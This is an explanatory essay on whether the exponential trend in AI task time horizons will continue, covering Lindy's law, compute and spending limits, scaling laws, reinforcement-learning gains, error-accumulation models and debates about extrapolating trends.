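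Alexander's list includes a wait of this kind. In 1976, the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with more than one layer, was nine years old, as the transformer is now. Lindy's law would have given a median wait of nine years for the next advance on the list, but modern deep learning took another 34. Under Lindy's law, a wait that long had about a one-in-five chance, so this case does not refute the law, but anyone who expected the next advance to arrive promptly would have been wrong for decades.

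The list is also easier to draw up in hindsight. It contains two advances from before 1970, one from 2010 and three from 2017 onward. This crowding may partly reflect faster progress and partly how well people remember recent steps. The starting dates are uncertain too. Researchers were using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, for machine translation about three years before the transformer appeared. Dating that advance to 2014 would lengthen the median wait from nine years to twelve.

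Later discoveries may be harder to make, but Alexander says that fields also attract more researchers, which usually keeps the time between advances roughly constant. The number of AI researchers has grown exceptionally fast, and AI systems will add to it, so he regards Lindy's law as an upper bound on the wait for the next advance. He also doesn't expect a long gap between discovery and use, because most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT were spent building up scale, whereas a technique discovered in 2030 could use the computing power that companies already have.

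He also argues that companies have little reason to pursue alternatives while language models still repay investment. If progress stalled, in his view, they would try the proposals they already had, and scaling would resume where it had stopped after a few months of confusion. This is the most useful part of the argument for extrapolation because it explains new techniques as a response to demand, but it also has the least evidence, since it assumes that one of those proposals works.

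François Chollet, co-founder of the ARC Prize for progress toward AGI, has complained that the industry overindulges in language models, and he thinks OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). If that focus has left the alternatives undeveloped, companies may need years to make one work, which would delay the next S-curve. Concentrating on one technology also has advantages. In the data that Sood and colleagues collected, each technology improved in smaller steps, with longer waits between them, when it had more rivals.

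Even if a new paradigm arrives promptly, progress may not follow the old line. Alexander expects the new paradigm to continue "at the same rate", but the slope of the overall trend depends on how much each new technique adds, and nothing fixes that amount in advance. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover, and cites the human brain as proof that it exists. It rejects the reply that a new paradigm would be just another variety of machine learning. If this is right, the next S-curve could rise far above the extrapolated line, even after a long plateau.

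## The rising spending and computing power behind the trend

Most of the models on these plots took far more computing power to train than the ones before them. The plots have dates on the horizontal axis, so they don't show this increase. Critics conclude that capability will keep rising at the same rate only if companies keep multiplying the money and computing power they put into training. Anyone who extends the line to 2030 is therefore also forecasting budgets, chip production and electricity supply.

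### What a fixed improvement costs

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a scaling law for a language model's prediction error, called its loss:

$$L = k\,C^{-0.05}$$

In the power law L = kC^(−0.05), L is the loss, C is training compute and k is a constant. To multiply the loss by a fraction f, a developer has to multiply compute by f^(−20), because 1/0.05 is 20.

| Reduction in loss | Compute needed | Time if compute grows 5-fold a year | Time if it grows 2.5-fold a year |
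|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 times | 8 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 8.2 times | 16 months | 28 months |
| 20% | 87 times | 2.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 50% | 1 million times | 8.6 years | 15 years |

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses OpenAI's chart of the scaling law. The chart shows a straight line, but both axes are logarithmic, and a millionfold increase in compute only halves the loss. Ord writes that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this steeply. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already achieved one halving, that the next would take another millionfold increase, and that the one after that was probably out of reach.

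Loss understates how much models improve, though. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. By the formula, each step cut the loss by only 19%, yet Ord agrees that the improvement was very noticeable.

Returns to compute look much better when measured by time horizon than by loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes trained with the same methods and estimates that the time horizon grows as compute to the power 0.45. At that rate, doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times as much compute, and the millionfold increase in compute that halves the loss would lengthen the horizon more than 500-fold. Returns still diminish, because the horizon grows more slowly than compute, but how severe this looks depends on what the vertical axis measures.

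Ord adds that better algorithms lower the constant k but don't change the exponent, so each further improvement still requires the same multiple of compute. In a forecast over time, though, a constant that falls every year works like extra compute. Ord cites estimates that compute grows fourfold each year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds. Together these are equivalent to 12-fold annual growth in compute, which lowers the loss by about 12% a year. Algorithms alone would lower it by about 5%.

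Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, intelligence rises steadily only while resources grow exponentially. If every tenfold increase in the budget buys one step of intelligence, a company that increases its budget tenfold every two years gains a step every two years. If it instead adds the same number of dollars each year, each step takes about ten times as long as the last. But Altman argued that the economic value of each step rises so steeply that there was "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

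### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI tracks many of these inputs on its dashboard. Its *Data Insights* adds individual companies' spending, and its *AI data centers* tracks the largest sites.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5-fold |
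| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
| Record power capacity of a single data centre, since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5-fold |

If a training run costs 3.5 times as much each year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, compute grows about fivefold a year, which matches the trend. On a logarithmic scale, nearly four fifths of that growth comes from larger budgets and the rest from better chips.

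These rates cannot all last, because a training run can only use chips that exist. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of the world's new chips needed for the largest run doubles every year. Growth in chip sales has already slowed from about sixfold in 2023.

### When the limits would arrive

AI companies' computing power can grow faster than the chip supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five.

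After that, the leading companies can grow only about as fast as the total. If chip performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year for the total to quadruple annually. Epoch AI suggests that capital spending on AI could be $1 trillion in 2027. Growing 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, between a sixth and a fifth of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI begins to accelerate the economy dramatically.

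Developers have also gained compute by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, partly because hardware and methods improve in the meantime. On current trends, developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If nothing replaced this source of growth, training compute that had been growing fivefold a year would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead.

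Construction plans suggest some slowing as well. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The largest site now has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site overtakes Hyperion, the record will grow only about 2.2-fold a year until then.

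Money may run short before chips do. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026. According to Epoch AI, this spending already takes up most of their operating profits. Axios also cites a Bloomberg report that investors had become less interested in OpenAI's shares because the company was spending so much on compute.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing power and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate it would spend about $40 billion a year. If spending then grew fourfold each year for two more years, it would reach $640 billion a year, close to what all the large cloud companies together planned to invest in 2026. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in new chip capacity has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically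 significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

None of these limits implies a sudden stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would still add chips each year, and the chips would keep improving.

### Time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues calculated how much a slowdown would delay METR's trend. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by A, a number that represents the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve A by running experiments, which also need compute:

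$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

E is the compute that goes into experiments, λ describes how much additional experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A soon settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. When training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g_C, the horizon grows at the rate

$$g_h = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

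where ε is the exponent of 0.45. The first term in the bracket represents the direct effect of training compute and the second its effect through better algorithms. Both scale with g_C, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

The model works only if ε stays constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The largest models fell a little below the line, and most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

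They then applied the model to OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Under this projection, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% success seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress toward them comes after the slowdown. If the returns to compute also diminish, and there are hints of this in the largest models, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

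These dates already look too late. If the best models had a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, one-month tasks are only two doublings away. Each doubling would have to take about three years for the 2033 forecast to come true.

The proportional relationship also fits poorly with the record since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, notes that horizons and compute had both grown roughly three- to fourfold a year, until horizon growth rose to about tenfold a year without a similar jump in compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume constant growth in both series up to 2025, so their model does not explain the change. Slower compute growth could still mean slower progress, even if the effect is not strictly proportional.

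### How much growth would survive

A less strict calculation splits the horizon's growth between compute and algorithms. Tadepalli does this with the estimates from Whitfill and colleagues. Algorithmic progress was worth 1.27 a year in natural logarithms, or about 3.5-fold, and training compute grew 4.5-fold, which is 1.50 in logarithms. The share from algorithms is therefore

$$s = \frac{1.27}{1.27 + 1.50} \approx 0.46$$

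If algorithms keep improving as before and compute growth falls to a fraction q of its old rate, the doubling time changes from T to

$$T' = \frac{T}{s + (1-s)\,q}$$

With METR's doubling time of 131 days and s at 46%, halving compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 131/0.73, or about 180 days. Compute would then grow 2.2-fold a year instead of fivefold, a little slower than chip sales are growing now. Stopping compute growth lengthens the doubling time to 131/0.46, or about 285 days. The next table adds results for the low and high ends of Tadepalli's range for s and for the case where algorithms depend entirely on compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume.

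| Share of growth from algorithms | Doubling time if compute growth halves | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 153 days | 185 days |
| 46% | 180 days | 285 days |
| 31% | 200 days | 423 days |
| Algorithms depend entirely on compute | 262 days | growth eventually stops |

Over three years, the horizon would grow about 330-fold if it doubled every 131 days, 68-fold if it doubled every 180 days, and 14-fold if it doubled every 285 days. Even 14-fold growth would be remarkable in most industries, but a forecast based on the 131-day doubling time would then be too high by a factor of more than 20.

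The 285-day figure may be too optimistic, because algorithms might not keep improving at the old rate without more compute. Researchers usually test an idea by training models with it, and the benefits of some ideas appear only at large scale. Whitfill and colleagues assume, in the version of their model that allows for diminishing returns, that training the final models takes only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute.

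The measured gains from algorithms also depend partly on model size. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older network designs with and without particular innovations and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for improvements that work equally well at any size. That is about 9% a year, whereas the 46% share is based on a 3.5-fold gain each year. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may therefore have needed growing compute to take effect.

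### Whether reinforcement learning was a one-time gain

Ord gives a more specific explanation for the faster growth since 2024 in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He says that growth in pretraining compute stalled, and companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at greater length. Scaling up reinforcement learning took little extra compute at first because companies had used so little for it. If it uses r times as much compute as pretraining, total training compute is proportional to 1 + r, so a tenfold increase in r adds much more to the total when r is already large.

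| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Total training compute rises |
|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09-fold |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| from 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord estimated that companies had already increased the computing power used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. They cannot repeat this, because another millionfold increase would multiply those costs by about a million. He expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

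Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns for the compute it uses. On OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, 100 times more inference compute (the compute for running a trained model) raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Future gains would then have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which companies pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

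Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis, the charts have few data points, and better reinforcement-learning methods can change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, a newer method had more than twice the slope of an older one. Epoch AI still agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs.

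*METR Time Horizons* used the argument to forecast that horizons would return to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a substantial share of compute. The fast period would have a lasting effect, since two years of 3.5-month doublings produce horizons about ten times as long as two years of seven-month doublings. But a forecaster who extended the fast trend would be assuming that companies could repeat gains they could obtain only once.

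If growth had continued at one doubling every 3.5 months from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the best models would have reached about 54 hours by November 2026. If it had slowed gradually to one doubling every seven months by the end of 2026, they would have reached about 30 hours, and if it had slowed at once, 16. METR's November update estimated 40 hours, almost exactly between the first two figures. This is evidence against an immediate return to the old seven-month pace, but the measurement error is too large to rule out a gradual one.

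Other evidence gives less support to a slowdown. METR's latest estimate is that time horizons double every 3.6 months. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose linearly, by 14 points a year, from September 2024 to November 2026, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the gain were running out, the rise should have slowed by now. The forecast looks better at 80% reliability. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons* observed that time horizons at that level had returned to about their earlier slope after o3, and another observed that Opus 4.6 lay on the line through o3 and GPT-5.2.

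The continued pace is consistent with Ord's accounting. Reinforcement learning may have stopped being cheap just as companies found other ways to improve their models, such as making them larger, as with Mythos, or using better training tasks. The acceleration would then have come from two successive one-time gains, and growth in 2027 would depend on what improvements companies find next.

### Revenue, cheaper models and AI research labour

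Forecasters who extend the line can reply that it already reflects growing inputs. Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020, and a forecaster who expects that trend to last has no reason to adjust the line for it. The objection applies only once input growth slows, so it matters much more for a forecast of 2032 than for one of 2028. Companies have already begun or planned much of the capacity they will use in 2028, because gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build.

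Rising revenue could also keep spending and computing power growing. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Ord accepts that each generation of models might earn enough to pay for the next, until electricity, chip production or data runs short. High demand today does not guarantee returns on investments many times larger, but it makes companies less likely to stop spending by choice.

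The cost of a given level of capability is falling quickly. Epoch AI estimates the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year, and Altman at tenfold. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025 to answer about 27% of the questions in a difficult mathematics benchmark. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at roughly a third of the cost. Falling costs largely resolve the worry that long reasoning will stay expensive, but they help less at the frontier, where companies are always paying for the newest capability. Total spending has also kept rising because usage grows faster than costs fall, according to Axios.

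If AIs do more of the research, algorithms could improve faster without a matching increase in human staff or chips, which would weaken the link between progress and compute much further. The same chips can already run more AI work than before. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. METR thinks AI probably caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, although EconoTimes reports that METR cited no decisive evidence.

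In Tadepalli's model, this feedback sustains itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers only if AIs take over research tasks quickly enough. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must also at least double the work AIs can do with the same compute. The central estimate is 1.07 doublings of work per doubling of effort, barely above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress accelerated on its own in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability.

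Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, while Whitfill and colleagues make that compute the only input to better algorithms. This is the main reason their forecasts differ for a world with a fixed supply of chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is zero when neither can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for research compute and research labour in two ways. They found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research compute, which means additional researchers could largely make up for missing chips. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the estimate was about zero, in which case even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for more computing power.

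## Whether a trend needs a known cause to be trusted

Disagreements like Tadepalli's with Whitfill and colleagues lead some forecasters to look for better evidence about what causes progress. Others extend the trend line without relying on a cause, since the trend has changed less than any explanation offered for it.

### The case for each side

People who want a known cause point out that the passing of time does not itself improve AI, and that a line fitted to release dates gives the same forecast whether or not the things that drove the growth are still there. Sourbut (2026), in *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, compares two laws from manufacturing. Moore's law relates the cost of a transistor to the date. Wright's law relates the cost of a product to the total number ever made, with each doubling of that total cutting the cost by roughly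 the same percentage. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20% and the total doubles every two years, the two laws give the same forecast. But if yearly output stops growing, the next three doublings take about 3, 6 and 12 years. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall more slowly, while a line fitted to the dates still predicts a 20% cut every two years.

People who trust the line reply that any list of causes is incomplete. Forecasters can see obstacles in advance, such as a shortage of training text, but most ways around them have not been invented yet, so anyone who reasons only from known causes will tend to expect the trend to end sooner than it does. A long trend has also usually outlasted some of its original causes. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) calls the repeated underestimation of AI "exponential blindness". Its example is the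 S-curve paper by Ge and colleagues, which appeared on the day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend.

The strength of this argument depends on which trends one counts. For example, a forecaster who extrapolated Spain's economic growth in 2008 would have been wrong for most of the next decade.

### Population and computer chips

World population shows how knowing the causes of a trend can justify rejecting an extrapolation. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The growth rate peaked within a decade of their paper. Since then the world has added about a billion people every 12 years, which was 2.1% a year when the population was four billion and 1% when it was eight billion. Demographers had reason to expect the slowdown,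 because families have fewer children as child mortality falls and as women gain schooling and contraception, and several countries had already gone through this change.

A causal explanation has to include a rate to help predict when a trend will end. A population of 1,000 growing at 0.9% a year would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. Like the argument that "all exponentials end," this calculation shows that the growth must stop but doesn't help predict when.

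The trend in computer chips continued partly because companies expected it to. From the 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers published shared roadmaps of what each generation of chips would require and when. A company that fell behind schedule could expect to lose customers to one that kept up, so companies spent more on research as the physics got harder. Such a trend can outlast the technique it began with, as long as someone will pay the rising cost. AI companies now order chips and power years ahead because they expect progress to continue. This supports the trend in the same way, but also makes it vulnerable if investors change their minds.

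### Errors that accumulate over many steps

The best-developed explanations of the time horizon start with errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, treat a task as a series of steps. A model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task. It completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting that equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

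$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, ln p is close to −(1 − p), where p is the accuracy on each step. The 50% length, the number of steps a model can complete without error half the time, is therefore about 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate doubles it. Going from 99% to 99.5% accuracy doubles the length, and the next doubling takes only another quarter of a point. Progress therefore seems to slow on a test of single steps while task length grows exponentially.

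In this model, growth slows if the error rate stops halving on schedule. Suppose that a rate ε₀ of errors never goes away, while the remaining errors start at ε₁ and shrink exponentially at the rate r. Then

$$H \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 e^{-rt}} = \frac{K}{1 + (\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_0)\,e^{-rt}}, \qquad K = \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon_0}$$

This is the S-curve, with a ceiling K that depends on the rate of permanent errors. One permanent error in 10,000 steps would put the ceiling at about 6,900 steps. Researchers could look for such a ceiling in advance by counting the short steps that every new model still fails.

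The model can also be checked against the pace of progress. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute under a standard scaling law. If compute growth and better algorithms together increase effective training compute 12-fold a year, as estimated earlier, the horizon should double about every 22 months. METR's doubling times are only a sixth to a third as long, so something other than lower prediction error must be removing most of the mistakes. Written reasoning is the most likely candidate, because Ward and colleagues found that horizons without it doubled only about once a year, and their uncertainty interval included 22 months.

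Sinha and colleagues tested their own assumptions with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy on every step would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

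To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers that the models could see. Even when that record was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy dropped further as they inserted more errors, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, and the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 432.

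When mistakes cause further mistakes, p is not constant. Fewer such mistakes may also explain why horizons began growing faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. That gain can happen only once, because there is nothing more to remove after earlier errors stop causing new ones.

### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses minutes of human working time instead of steps, so nobody has to decide what a step is. If the chance of failing is the same in every minute, success on a task of length t is

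$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the 50% horizon h is a half-life, like that of a radioactive material. An AI with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If the failure rate halves every seven months, the horizons at all success levels double every seven months. This fits the first METR data, in which the 50% and 80% horizons doubled every 212 and 213 days. The model predicts slower growth only if the failure rate begins to fall more slowly.

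In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

in which k = 1 means a constant failure rate and a smaller k means one that declines during the task. Every AI model had a k below 1, usually near 0.6, and people had 0.37. This matters most for work that needs high reliability. An AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has a 99% horizon of 10 minutes under the constant rate and 37 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as his, so nobody knows how long a task current models can complete 99% of the time.

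The decline in the failure rate may not be real. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks, and a 90% chance on the other half. In the first hour, 30% of attempts fail. Of the attempts still going at the start of each later hour, 24% fail in the second and 19% in the third. The failure rate appears to fall, although it never changes on any task, because the surviving attempts are increasingly on the easier tasks.

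*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve cannot rule out such a mixture when METR's β is 1 or less. It also proves that the same curve can arise even if failure rates rise during every task. Repeated attempts help separate these cases, because two attempts at the same task end the same way more often when tasks differ more in difficulty. Zhao used this to reanalyse METR's data and found no clear sign of a falling rate. In the main analysis, the rate rose during tasks for nine of the ten leading models in TH1.1. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten showed a clear rise.

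Even this method assumes that the first half of a long task is as hard as the same work given as a separate task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments, and it failed in each. In the first, the open model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps and in 573 of 800 when it had 48. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. A longer task can therefore make the same steps harder, and researchers who record results only at the end of a task cannot distinguish this from accumulating errors.

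*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares exponential decay with METR's curve on a set of mathematical programming problems. The two rank the models almost identically, so the comparison does not favour either explanation. Both describe how success falls with task length at a given time, but neither explains why the failure rate keeps halving from year to year.

### Training data as the cause

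Sourbut tentatively attributes the trend to training data. In this account, an AI learns subtasks from similar examples, and its failure rate is the share of subtasks in a field that it has not yet learned. Developers have increased the relevant data exponentially. If the failure rate falls as a power of the amount of data, the horizon grows exponentially too.

Sourbut guesses that practice data for coding and mathematics, which developers generate by letting models attempt problems, has been growing perhaps tenfold a year. Generating more data takes more computing power, so Sourbut expects growth to slow to about fourfold a year, possibly in 2026, and eventually to 1.5-fold, the rate at which hardware improves. Under a power law, the doubling time is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the data's yearly growth factor. METR's latest doubling time of 110 days would become 183 days at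 fourfold growth and 625 days at 1.5-fold.

Sourbut's essay predicted a slowdown "quite soon." METR's November update, six months later, showed none, but it is too early to call the prediction wrong. Sourbut's account also implies that skill in software will transfer poorly to medicine or robotics. METR's weaker results on tasks that need judgment are consistent with that.

Two series that both grow exponentially always fit a power law. If log D = a + gt and log h = b + rt, then log h is a linear function of log D with slope r/g, whether D is data, compute, spending or the number of AI researchers. An account of this kind therefore cannot identify the cause from the fit over time alone. Whitfill and colleagues' comparison within model families partly avoids this problem, which is a reason to give compute more weight than data as an explanation.

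Readers in the LessWrong thread *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* also asked whether an AI fails the same subtasks every time or any of them at random. The remedy for fixed failures is more training examples, while retries and checking would help with random ones. A given model always passes or always fails a high share of METR's tasks, which suggests fixed failures, but plenty of tasks fall in between. Another reader proposed comparing the AI's failure rate with that of people. In that version, the horizon bends upward and becomes infinite as AIs match people on every subtask, so the same basic mechanism can predict either a slowdown or an acceleration.

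### What the height of the line means

Forecasters can correctly predict that a line will continue and still not know what AI will be able to do at a given point on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this objection in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a line that has been straight for many years will often stay straight for another year or two. But nobody could have worked out in advance how well a model plays chess from its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Similarly, they argue that nobody knows which height on any such graph corresponds to an AI that could kill everyone.

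This affects the time horizon less than perplexity, because a horizon of one week at least refers to week-long tasks. The larger thresholds are still guesses. In the *AI 2027* model, the two forecasters' targets for a superhuman coder are 6.3 doublings apart, or nearly two years at METR's latest pace, and more data on the slope would not narrow that gap.

In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation works for tasks that AIs can already do with some competence and fails for tasks they cannot do at all. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do, which did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions about a text. A forecaster who extrapolated from the abilities in that table would have predicted improvements in them but missed these new ones. Erdil finds the same mistake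 in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years, because the estimate is based on tasks that language models could already take over.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough for human intelligence. The brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a person has used about 10²⁴ by the age of 30, and the largest training runs passed that total around 2023. Developers still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, while AI developers have used perhaps 10³⁰ so far. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the 15 orders of magnitude between those figures, and developers add three by 2030, they have a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors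 in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The three added orders of magnitude also come from extrapolating a trend. Erdil's method extrapolates compute, which has clearer units, instead of capabilities, and adds a very uncertain guess about the endpoint. His objection is also stronger against forecasts about robotics or whole jobs than against METR's trend line, because METR can at least rank software tasks by length even when no AI can yet do them. He thinks naive extrapolation makes people expect too little from AI, while most critics worry that it makes them expect too much.

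### Lindy's law under ignorance

Scott Alexander, who uses Lindy's law to estimate the wait for a new paradigm, also proposes it as a default for people who reject every causal model. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he says that the best forecast comes from understanding the process, but that under true ignorance a trend should last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, which makes it seven years old. By the same formula as for paradigms, the chance that it ends within two more years is

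$$1 - \frac{7}{9} \approx 22\%$$

He illustrates the reasoning with a geyser. If a sign says it last erupted 100,000 years ago, a visitor is extraordinarily unlikely to arrive in the hour before the next eruption. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, another eruption within the hour is quite likely.

The 22% depends on a particular version of the law. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that if the median remaining life always equals the current age t₀, the chance of lasting to age t is t₀/t. If the mean remaining life always equals the current age, the chance is (t₀/t)². Both are Pareto distributions, and Alexander's phrase "on average" could describe either, but his 22% uses the median.

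| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Ends within two years (median version) | Ends within two years (mean version) | Lasts four more years (median version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 33% | 69% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 33% |

The start date affects the forecast more than the version of the law does. Alexander also describes the law as a way to forecast when a mysterious trend will next change shape, based on the time since it last did. METR's trend changed shape in 2024, so by that description it is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing again by late 2028. The seven-year figure suits the looser claim that AI will keep improving quickly at some pace. The law doesn't predict the direction of the change in either case, and the change could be a further acceleration.

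Ord also explains why Lindy's law might hold. Suppose a trend has a fixed but unknown yearly risk of ending, and every value up to some maximum seems equally likely at first. Each year the trend survives makes the high values less plausible, so its expected remaining life grows. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the trend's age, the long-run result has the same form as the mean version. If the risk rises exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the law fails altogether. A trend that depends on exponentially growing spending may face this last kind of risk, because it uses up any fixed supply of money, chips or electricity at an exponential rate.

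The age of a famous trend may be weaker evidence than the age of a geyser, because people look at a technology when it is in the news, whereas the geyser visitor arrives at a random moment. Suppose, as an artificial example, that the number of people looking at METR's plot doubles every year until the trend ends. About half of everyone who ever looks at it then does so in the trend's final year, however long the trend lasted.

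Alexander argues that people who say the line will stop have the burden of proof and should either offer a model or accept the default. But anyone extending the line to 2030 has the same burden, because under the default, the trend has only a 33% to 69% chance of lasting that long.

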